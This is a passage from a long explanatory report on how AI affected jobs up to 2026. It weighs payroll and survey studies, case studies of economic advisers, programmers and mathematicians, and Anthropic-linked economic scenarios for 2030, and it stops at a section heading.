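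National surveys show a much smaller gap than ADP does. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers was about 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, which could be due to chance. In the ADP records it was 13 points. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gap exceeds 20 points in both. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey.

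ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm and more likely to be in manufacturing. If small new companies are hiring the juniors that big ones turn away, the ADP sample would include the lost jobs but miss the new ones. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, reports that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. The researchers call the study descriptive and say it can't show how much of the gap AI caused.

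### Unemployment among new graduates

If firms have stopped hiring young people, more graduates should be looking for work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) tests this with the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. It compares unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education in June, July and August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years. Comparing summers matters because new graduates enter the job market then, and their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than during the rest of the year.

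The unemployment rate for recent college graduates was 7.3% in the summer of 2026, compared with 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). It did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted people who want a job but aren't actively looking, whom the official rate leaves out. Including this "sidelined" group added nearly two points to the rate but didn't change the conclusion. Unemployment in 2026 was somewhat related to how easily an occupation's work can be done remotely.

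The result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the graduate job market. It conflicts less with the payroll study than headlines suggest. A graduate who wanted to be a junior analyst and now manages a restaurant is missing from the exposed occupations in ADP's records but isn't unemployed. The ADP figures imply a net loss of about two jobs per 100 young workers since 2022. Even if everyone affected had become unemployed, the unemployment rate would have risen by about two percentage points, and a survey with few new graduates could easily miss part of that.

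Other figures for graduates look worse, though they don't show the cause. *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (Zahn, 2026) cites New York Federal Reserve data in which 5.6% of recent graduates were unemployed, compared with 4.2% of all workers. Four years earlier, the two rates were nearly the same.

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, points out in *Class of 2026* (2026) that unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees. The institute thinks AI is probably not the reason, because graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to it. But a graduate who can't find an office job may take a shop job that would otherwise have gone to someone without a degree. If that happens often, AI could raise unemployment in both groups, and comparing them would hide some of its effect. Fairlie and Wu's comparison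 with young non-graduates has the same weakness, although their comparison with graduates over 30 does not.

### Denmark, France, Canada and Ireland

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, teaching and journalism, at some 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, and compared people who had adopted chatbots with people who hadn't, and workplaces that encouraged the tools with those that didn't. AI had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%.

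Workers in the Danish study said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time, or roughly an hour in a 37-hour week. A saving that small gives an employer little reason to change anyone's salary. These results describe the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, not agents that can finish a project on their own. The study compared people who already had jobs, so it offers little evidence about graduates who never got one. Within those limits, the evidence is strong, because the researchers knew who used AI instead of inferring it from job titles.

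In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found the same kind of hiring decline in France as in the United States. They used government records of hires and departures from 2019 to March 2026, and had a language model score French occupations by what AI could do. Translators, journalists and financial analysts were among the most exposed. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, which amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed jobs.

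Permanent contracts also ended less often, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. If an exposed occupation used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100, it now hires 72 and loses 77, so it shrinks by five people a year rather than the 28 it would lose if departures had not fallen. A less exposed occupation that started from the same figures would hire 92.5 and lose 94, so it would shrink by 1.5. On these assumptions, the two occupations differ by about 20 hires a year, but their yearly changes in headcount differ by only 3.5.

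Young people outside the firm still face 28% fewer openings than before, even though the firm's headcount hardly changes. The French firms that reported using AI intensively employed about as many people in total as other firms. Firms hire partly to replace people who leave, so if workers in general became more reluctant to change jobs, that alone would reduce hiring. But it could explain the French pattern without AI only if workers in exposed occupations had become more reluctant than others, perhaps because they saw fewer openings elsewhere.

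In November 2026, a Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else was making it harder for young Canadians to find work. AI may still have reduced hiring in exposed jobs, but a study that looked only at those jobs would wrongly attribute the whole decline to AI.

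Irish results are closer to the French ones. An Irish government report quoted by Gizmodo concludes that firms have adjusted to AI mainly by hiring fewer people, not by replacing existing staff. According to SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the US and the UK from 2022.

Computer programming is the field where falling employment is easiest to link to automation. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in the sector has declined over two years in both France and the United States, while its value added (what it produces minus what it buys in) has trended upwards. A fall in employment alone could mean that customers wanted less software. Rising output with fewer workers is consistent with displacement, but also with an industry recovering from hiring too many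 people during the pandemic.

### Asking people whether AI took their job

In an August 2026 YouGov survey, about 3% of respondents said they had lost a job because of AI. That share is small compared with public fears about AI, and it is consistent with the finding from payroll data that few firms have dismissed people from occupations exposed to AI.

Survey answers about losing work to AI can overstate or understate the losses. Someone who loses a job may blame AI because the employer did, and critics accuse companies of citing AI to justify cuts they wanted to make anyway. But a graduate whose application goes unanswered can't know that the firm cut its junior positions from eight to six. If displacement happens mainly through reduced hiring, most of the people it affects can't report it. A survey can therefore show that dismissals for AI are uncommon, but it can't measure how much less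 employers hire.

### Output per hour and the labour share

If machines were doing much of the economy's thinking, output per hour of human work should rise quickly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in non-farm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That growth rate is close to the long-run average and at the low end of its range over the past two years.

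Suppose thinking tasks take up 30% of all working hours. If AI had halved the time those tasks need within a single year, output per hour would have risen by nearly 18% with nothing else changed, which hasn't happened. If AI had cut that time by 3%, as the Danish workers' time savings suggest, output per hour would have risen by less than 1%. A gain that small could be hidden in the figures by ordinary variation from year to year.

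Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, as International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This figure is lower than the 60% that economists often give for labour's share of production in rich countries, partly because it leaves out the earnings of self-employed people.

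Employees' share of national income can fall while their pay rises. If national income grows from $100 to $110 and total pay grows by 5%, from $52 to $54.60, employees' share falls from 52% to 49.6%, although each of them may be better off. In Restrepo's model, labour's share falls towards zero, but total wages never drop below their starting level.

Workers' share of gross domestic income has also been falling, with interruptions, since around 1970, so most of the decline happened before AI models were on sale. Economists have many explanations for it, including cheaper machinery, foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies with small workforces. The AI boom can lower the share without replacing any workers, because companies that sell chips earn enormous profits with relatively few employees. Gross domestic income also includes depreciation, the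 wear and tear on equipment. When firms install expensive chips that become outdated within a few years, depreciation rises and workers' share shrinks.

Even if AI caused a fall in labor's share of income, that wouldn't show that thinking had become less scarce. The share combines the pay of cleaners, drivers and surgeons, so it falls equally whether skilled thinkers or everyone else lose ground. It could also stay constant while accountants' pay dropped and plumbers' pay rose, even though that shift in pay would be good evidence that the scarcity was ending. The college wage premium is a better guide, and it has narrowed only modestly so far.

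### Changes that don't appear in the records

Payroll records don't show jobs that were never created. If a founder who would once have hired 15 people to start an accounting firm now hires five to work with AI, the records show a growing firm and five new jobs. Researchers can only estimate the other ten by comparing occupations exposed to AI with others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude new firms from their main sample, but they cite evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller and more senior workforces. Their results were similar when they let firms enter and leave the sample, though ADP, which supplied the payroll data, has few very small clients.

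Employment records also classify people by job title rather than by the work they do. A translator who used to write translations and now corrects a machine's is still a translator, even if the new work is worth half as much to clients. The freelance markets showed this sort of loss in the price per job. The opposite can happen when a clerk learns to supervise AI systems and takes on much of what an analyst used to do. Neither change shows up in a headcount, and a new occupation has no category until statisticians add one. Job titles are missing for about 30% of the ADP sample, and the researchers fill the gaps where they can with the same worker's earlier or later title.

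AI's effects on employment can also take longer to appear than the period the data cover. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury, says that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment because firms have adopted it only modestly and too little time has passed. Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 French firms on AI in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mostly in support functions. The firms expected bigger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. These expectations may be wrong, as firms' plans for new technology often are, but the same firms will decide how many people to hire.

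Timing affects the sceptical studies more than the others. The Danish data end in 2024, and the national survey comparison covers the same year, before agents could complete long tasks. Fairlie and Wu chose the summer of 2026 partly because they think it may be the first in which firms used AI widely enough for an effect on graduates to be measurable. If so, a finding of no effect before then is weak evidence about what the technology can do to jobs. A large effect found in 2023, when employers had hardly begun to use AI, is also more likely to have another cause.

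## Economic advisers, programmers and mathematicians

Unlike employment records, studies of a single profession can show what is left of a job once AI can do its central task. Some economic advisers, programmers and mathematicians have examined this in their own work. AI can now produce much of the analysis, code and proofs that they trained for years to write.

### Ten advisers instead of 35

The Council of Economic Advisers, founded in 1946, advises the US president on economic policy. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, chaired it under Barack Obama from 2013 to early 2017. In October 2026 he launched Econvitals, a website of economic data and commentary that he built mostly with Anthropic's Claude. Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, quotes him as saying that if he ran the council today and had to choose between 20 staff and current AI systems, he would "somewhat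 regretfully and sadly" choose the AI.

Many former colleagues objected, and Furman set out his reasons at length a week later. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did in his time. That staff included about ten senior economists, many of them professors on leave, and about ten juniors, often about to start a PhD. In his smaller council, AI would do most of the analysis and drafting, and the remaining staff would spend much of their time testing ideas on economists and officials and trying to persuade them.

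As a junior at the Council of Economic Advisers under Bill Clinton, Furman wrote short analyses and memos, followed the economic data, worked on the forecast and helped with speeches for Joseph Stiglitz and then Janet Yellen. He thinks AI could do 95% of that work if senior people directed it. The other 5% was accompanying Stiglitz on trips and doing things like finding him a new tie after a spill. The chair spends most of the time in meetings, briefing the president, testifying to Congress and giving speeches. Because of these differences in the work, Furman says AI could replace him as a junior but not as chair, regardless of whether the junior or the chair was smarter.

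Furman makes the same point about the National Economic Council, another White House office that hires similar people. Its staff run meetings, build coalitions and push policies through government departments, so he expects most of its juniors to be safer from AI than some of the senior economists at his old council. An exposure index that rated them all as economists would not show this difference.

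The chair is protected partly because other people insist on dealing with a person. Congress wants to question someone who is answerable for the advice, however good a machine's testimony might be. This part of the job would survive a large improvement in AI, but it requires very few people.

Furman's evidence that AI can do the rest comes mainly from his own projects. Irwin writes that analysis on the scale of Econvitals used to take thousands of hours and a budget of more than a million dollars. Furman had some research assistants and used OpenAI's Codex to cross-check Claude. He also built a system called Paperwright, which writes whole economics papers. One 65-page paper took about six hours, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), and Furman judged it below the standard of a mid-level journal. In *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper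 Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (2026), Furman describes typing one sentence about the UK minimum wage and finding a 90-page paper three hours later, after teaching a class and having lunch.

These projects are good evidence that AI can do the kind of analysis the council produced. The evidence for the number ten is much weaker, because it is the judgement of one expert who knows the work well but chose the demonstrations himself. A proper trial could give a team of ten the questions that the council answered in, say, 2015, with only the data available then, and ask officials to compare the two sets of memos without knowing which was which.

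### What the council is for

Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under Joe Biden, thinks Furman underrates how much of the work is explaining things to particular people. Irwin (2026) reports in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* that, in Bernstein's view, a White House wants to know how a jobs report fits the president's agenda and that day's trip to Iowa, as well as how markets will react. He calls reading the room "paramount" and doubts that AI will ever do it well.

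But Furman also leaves the meetings to people, so the two former chairs disagree mostly about how much of the work people still have to do, which neither has measured. The council needs 10 or 11 people if they have to do 30% of the work that 35 staff used to do, and 17 or 18 if they have to do half.

Claudia Sahm, who worked for Furman at the council and later devised a well-known recession warning signal, has a more fundamental objection. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises her Bloomberg Opinion reply in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026). She thinks Furman puts the council's tasks ahead of its mission, and that the most important part of that mission is to stop bad ideas. The Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was write a memo, while on the council's staff in the 1960s, opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs.

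In Sahm's experience, staff economists are more likely to say no than the chair and the other members are. Presidents choose the members partly because they share the president's aims, while many staff are on loan from a university or the Federal Reserve and have less to lose. She also found that junior staff who had not yet absorbed all the doctrines of economics were often best at noticing that something was wrong.

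Sahm's claim that AI models often fail to point out bad ideas is the weaker part of her argument, because users can ask for criticism. EconoTimes reports that the economist Matthew Kahn gave a published climate paper to an AI reviewing service and got back a 28-page critique. Her point about independence is harder to answer. A critique stops a policy only if somebody with standing presents it to the president and stands by it. A White House that dislikes its AI system's objections can reword the question without anyone having to resign.

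Sahm also recalls the president asking about a Federal Reserve survey that a magazine article had publicized. It found that nearly half of Americans could not find $400 in an emergency without borrowing or selling something, and the president asked how this could still be true seven years into a recovery. The economists searched every dataset they could find and wrote several memos. Sahm says AI would have sped up the data work but could not have written a better answer, because at the time nobody had one.

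This argument has become far less convincing, since AI has been solving previously unsolved mathematical problems for much of 2026. Still, a program can check a proof but not an explanation of why families have no savings, so if an AI had offered the president a new explanation, economists would have had to decide whether to believe it.

Casey Mulligan, who served on the council in Donald Trump's first term, reports the opposite of what Furman expects. He built AI tools at two federal offices and found that the offices then needed more economists, because faster and better research led officials to ask for more of it. This is elastic demand again, with officials' requests in place of customers' orders. The same may not happen at the council, because the president doesn't have more time to read memos when they take less work to write.

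### Learning to be chair

Furman learned to be chair partly by doing the junior job that he now thinks AI could do. He writes that he would not be who he is today without that experience and the mentorship of Stiglitz and Yellen. In a post that Irwin quotes, Sahm points out that Furman's staff went on to found the Yale Budget Lab, run economic policy at the Treasury and lead a Federal Reserve institute.

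Furman shares the worry. He warned in an interview with Bloomberg that the biggest risk from AI may be that it undermines how people learn the jobs that remain, as the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reports in *Бывший экономист Белого дома Фурман предрек замену экономистов на ИИ* (2026).

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* (2026) that AI has cut the subsidy that paid for these apprenticeships. Suppose a junior costs $90,000 a year and writes memos worth $90,000. The memos cover the salary, so the training costs the employer nothing extra. If AI can write the same memos for $5,000, hiring the junior costs $85,000 more than using AI, and that difference is now the price of a year's training.

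The council has little reason to pay for training juniors, because most of its staff are temporary and take what they learn to other employers. But hiring fewer juniors could greatly reduce the supply of future chairs. If the council employed ten juniors at a time and each stayed two years, 50 people would see the job from inside over a decade, compared with ten people if it employed two at a time.

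Furman suggests that universities such as Harvard will have to become more like professional schools, and that students must get much better at working with AI and at recognising where human judgement still matters. Sahm would rather redesign the junior job. She agrees that looking after machines all day would waste young economists' talent, but she thinks whether they end up doing so depends on how employers define the job, not on what AI can do. The council has always been short of time, and she still regrets a mistake she made there in a hurry. AI could provide another round of checking and give juniors more time to think. Her version of the job trains more people and costs more, so a government would have to decide that the training was worth the money.

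### More code, few more releases

The data on programmers is better than the data on economic advisers, because software records who wrote each change and when. At the company that He and colleagues studied, where reviewers fell behind after an order to double output, the average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share that developers had to reverse did not rise.

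The extra output looks like real work. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces, and each developer delivered about twice as many new features. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request, well below the cost of an hour of a programmer's time.

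It is less certain how much of the doubling AI caused. Developers' own use of AI accounts for a rise of about 50%, and the rest of the increase came at the same time for everyone, in early 2026. That part could have come from better models, which all the developers were using by then, or from another change at the company.

The gain was also similar across engineering grades, from the lowest to the most senior. Managers gained the most, with about 86% more pull requests after adopting AI. Many had written little code before, so AI seems to have let people who knew what the software should do write more of it themselves. Autor and Thompson predicted something like this, arguing that automating standard code would let more people into the field. At this company, however, the newcomers to coding were managers who already had jobs.

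According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the upper end, 2.8 times the activity produced 1.3 times the releases, so each release now involves about twice as much coding activity.

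Review probably explains part of the gap. In He and colleagues' data, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the order, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled. Changes that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion but went through no more rounds of revision, so it seems they mostly waited for somebody's attention.

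Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, have the same shortage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. The difference disappears when every contributor counts equally, so it must come from a few very prolific ones. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

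*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that about two-thirds of AI-assisted pull requests came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Most AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review, and projects approved those from contributors with little ownership faster than those from core members, even though outsiders know the code least.

But if projects are skipping review, a shortage of reviewers can't be the whole reason releases lag so far behind. Coordination also takes time. Two changes can clash if they affect the same part of a program, and the number of pairs that could clash rises from 45 with ten unfinished changes to 190 with 20. Somebody also has to decide what belongs in the next version, test the parts together and tell customers what has changed.

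The remaining explanation is limited demand. People have limited time to use software, and a product that already does what its users want gains little from a second update in the same month. If releases rose by 30% and downloads stayed flat, the average release would get 23% fewer downloads.

The gap between activity and releases is consistent with a shortage of review, a shortage of coordination or limited demand, and it makes a large difference to programmers which of these matters most. A shortage of review would make experienced reviewers more valuable, and a shortage of coordination would do the same for people who can organise a project and decide what to build. If demand is the limit, the industry needs fewer programmers, and being good at review won't help many of them.

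### A third of the famous problems

Mathematicians have experienced the most abrupt change. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, so the pace was at least 68 times the earlier average. The previous record for a whole year was four.

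Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This doesn't support the earlier view of some mathematicians that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can refute a conjecture without any deep theory. The problems are ranked by number of mentions, which measures how famous a problem is, not how hard or useful it is. AI companies have a reason to aim at famous problems, so the rate for obscure ones may be quite different. A list of open problems also contains only questions that people have already thought to ask.

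The low cost of checking explains much of the speed. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language that a program such as Lean verifies step by step. Suppose an attempt costs $100 in compute and only one in 1,000 succeeds. If a program checks each attempt for free, a proof costs $100,000 on average. If a mathematician had to spend $3,000 worth of time checking each attempt, a proof would cost $3.1 million.

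When answers are easy to check, AI developers can make enormous numbers of attempts. Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. That is 880,000 hours of work, about as much as 440 people do in a year.

Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, has written about several of these results. His *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) discusses a counterexample that somebody found with Anthropic's Fable model. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to move each point in space to another point. Roughly, it held that if such a map scales volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. A map that meets this condition but sends two different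 points to the same place refutes the conjecture, because no map could then send both points back to where they started.

Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. As the post's title suggests, mathematicians still wanted someone to explain how the counterexample works and where it might have come from, even though nobody needed Tao to confirm that it was correct.

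Lean can verify that a proof's conclusion follows from its assumptions as written, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Verification also doesn't show which ideas in the proof will be useful elsewhere.

Credit has also become harder to assign. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method for the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Tao reported on his blog that Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a stronger result in November.

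### Testing for understanding

The profession's institutions have responded by trying to reward understanding directly. A good paper used to be strong evidence that its author understood the subject, because hardly anyone could have written it without that understanding. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee explains its response in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026).

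These rules, which the committee calls experimental, limit each author to five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so a careless one can harm their reputations. Each must include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, so the committee evidently cares more about whether authors understand their results than about how they found them.

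A video is a fairly weak test of understanding, since an author could memorize an AI's explanation and viewers can't ask questions. But learning an explanation well enough to give it convincingly takes time, and someone who does so has probably understood at least part of the work.

Despite the rules, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice the roughly 800 that each of the previous two editions had drawn. If each paper needs three reviews, reviewers have to write about 2,600 more reviews than before. If the conference accepts as many papers as in earlier years, an author's chance of acceptance roughly halves. Submissions might have risen even more without the cap, so the total doesn't show that the cap failed.

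Hiring committees have the same difficulty. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty. Committees would consider at most three works a candidate has produced since July 2026, along with any earlier ones, and would test how well the candidate understands them. Someone who used AI to write 20 papers would then have no advantage over someone who wrote three.

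The proposal treats the two periods differently, presumably because a paper written before AI could prove such theorems is still good evidence of its author's ability. This helps researchers who already have a record. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2020 can present six years of earlier papers, while someone who started in 2025 has almost nothing besides the three papers that count. The test of understanding is the younger researcher's main chance to make up the difference.

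*Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who says that some of his colleagues are exhilarated by AI but most feel grief. Strogatz finds AI a very good tutor in areas outside his expertise, yet he also asks what the point of the work is now. A person can value understanding for its own sake, but universities have mostly awarded jobs for proving things first.

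### Three professions compared

Goldsmith-Pinkham divides knowledge work into production, verification (whether the output is correct) and judgement (whether it is what anyone wanted). AI has made production easy in all three professions, but they differ in how much verification a machine can do. Software can verify most of a proof and some of a program's code. An economic memo is harder to verify, because two competent analyses of the same minimum wage can reach different conclusions without a factual error in either. Furman says anybody could now write 300 factually correct papers a year and hopes economists will write better ones instead. Scott Wallsten, who interviewed him about Paperwright, asks how policymakers will know which study to believe if every side can produce one overnight.

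| Profession | Skill that AI made cheaper | Skill that is still scarce | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic advisers | Analysing data, drafting memos | Persuading, testifying, refusing | People who want to enter through a junior post |
| Programmers | Writing code | Reviewing it, deciding what to build | Beginners, whose main skill was writing code |
| Mathematicians | Finding proofs | Explaining them, choosing questions | Researchers with no record from before 2026 |

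The skills in the third column are scarce in the strict sense that another hour of them is worth having. It is much less clear whether they now earn a larger premium. In the wage data for exposed occupations, juniors have lost pay and seniors have not clearly gained any. Reviewers' load doubled at He and colleagues' company, and nothing suggests that their pay rose. Mathematicians who explain other people's theorems well have rarely earned more than those who prove new ones. The STOC rules and the hiring proposal are early attempts to change that.

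These three professions are also a poor sample of cognitive work. They attract attention because AI has had striking results in them, and all three produce text or symbols that AI can handle directly. Goldsmith-Pinkham cites a US Census Bureau survey in which only about a quarter of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks, with much higher rates in fields such as information and education. In another survey, about 40% of American adults used generative AI for work, but it took up about 5% of working hours. One White House office, one enthusiastic software company and one branch of research can show how a profession may change, but not how many people the change will affect.

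The people cited here also have a stake in the debate. Furman was promoting a website he had built with AI, and several of his critics were defending jobs they had once held.

All three professions could run short of experts if AI does the work that used to train them. Anna Wong, Bloomberg's chief US economist, says in a post that Irwin quotes that it is very empowering for a senior person not to depend on anyone, but she also calls the prospect of experts growing old without successors "a disaster waiting to happen". The senior person benefits now, but the firm may not notice the shortage of successors until that person retires.

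## Forecasts and scenarios

Payroll and wage records stop in 2026, while most of the strong claims about AI concern later years. Writers approach those years with scenarios or forecasts. A scenario starts from assumptions and works out what follows, so it can show whether a story is consistent and which assumption matters most, but not how likely the story is. A forecast attaches a date or a probability to an event. Other people can score it later if the forecaster defined the event clearly enough for everyone to agree on whether it happened. Even then, a single forecast of 50% is compatible with either outcome, and only a long record shows how good a forecaster is.

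### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy up to the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that sells Claude, published the paper. In the model, AI directly affects only the tasks of cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of workers. The remaining workers include electricians and cooks.

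When AI does a task alone, the pay for it goes to the owners of the machines. When AI helps a worker, the task takes less time, and customers buy more of it, but only enough to use up about half the time saved. Either way, firms want fewer people in cognitive jobs. Pay in those jobs falls too slowly to keep everyone employed, so firms lay some people off. Meanwhile, as the economy gets richer, people buy more building, repair and care, and employers in those fields advertise more jobs. Office workers can apply, but an hour spent searching outside their own occupational group is only 17% as effective as an hour inside it in normal times, and 4% as effective in the extreme scenario.

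| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of that use in which AI works alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| *Results at the start of 2030* | | | |
| Output (GDP), compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
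| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, AI takes part in 30% of all tasks (0.5 × 0.6), or almost half of today's cognitive work. By 2030, output is growing 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The labour share falls from 60% to 45%, but because output is 32% higher, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). Owners of capital get the whole gain, and their income is 81% higher.

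In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) treats the unchanged total as the central point. He ran the paper's code out to ten years and found that only the modest scenario would then require a transfer to keep workers as a whole from losing.

The equality is partly a coincidence, because it depends on how readily investors supply more capital when returns rise, a number that Korinek and colleagues chose rather than measured. They reran the extreme scenario with other values, and their figures imply that total pay would be about a sixth lower than without AI if capital grew slowly, and about a sixth higher if investors supplied any amount at the usual return. Workers would therefore gain from faster construction of chip factories and data centres, even though these replace some of them.

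The extreme scenario also shifts a large amount of pay between workers, which the total does not show. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31% less, and other workers gain nearly the same amount. Pay in cognitive jobs falls by about a third relative to pay elsewhere. The model starts everyone on the same wage, so it includes no premium for trained thinking. But if college graduates' pay fell by the same proportion relative to other workers' pay, the college premium would drop from roughly 78% in 2026 to about 18%, which would be close to the end of scarcity for human thinking.

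How quickly pay adjusts determines whether the harm to cognitive workers appears mainly as lost jobs or as lower pay. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive pay adjusted at once, it would fall by 42%, and only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay took about seven years to adjust halfway, it would end up 2.8% higher than without AI, and 24% would be unemployed. The AI is equally capable in both cases, but someone tracking only unemployment would see severe harm when pay adjusts slowly and almost none when it adjusts at once.

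Korinek and colleagues estimate that restoring cognitive workers' income in the extreme scenario would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. They say no country has done this for workers displaced by technology. Tabarrok thinks this is too pessimistic, partly because a young person can train as a nurse instead of an accountant without ever being unemployed. He concedes that this matters less by 2030 than over ten years. Even if no young people enter cognitive work and one in 40 cognitive workers retires each year, retirement removes only about 9% of them in three and a half years, less than half of the fall in cognitive jobs. He also suggests taxing consumption instead of wages, which would help people who still have jobs but do less for those who don't.

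Workers as a whole can also lose when AI is less capable. In one case, AI is only as capable as in the substantial scenario, but it does nearly all its work alone, people create no new tasks and capital grows slowly. GDP is then 7.2% higher, but total pay falls by about 7%. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this kind of AI a "so-so technology". Less capable AI can make the losers harder to compensate because it produces less to share.

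Even in the extreme scenario, people are far from obsolete. Nearly four in five of the cognitive jobs of mid-2026 still exist, and AI plays no part in 70% of all tasks. This result partly follows from the model's assumptions, which leave out advances in robotics and limit AI's effects to the 62% of tasks that belong to cognitive occupations. No settings could have made people obsolete by 2030, so the result is not evidence against obsolescence later.

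Anthropic has an interest in these numbers, though it isn't obvious in which direction, since large effects make its product look powerful and small ones make it look harmless. Amodei, its chief executive, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, quotes Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the paper, as seeing no significant impact on the American labour market so far. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), the company won't say which scenario it thinks is more likely.

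The best protection against bias is that outsiders can check the equations and change the assumptions in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* The paper also lists objections from economists who read a draft. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show, or that the model underestimated how much AI could speed up research.

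### A crisis that feeds itself

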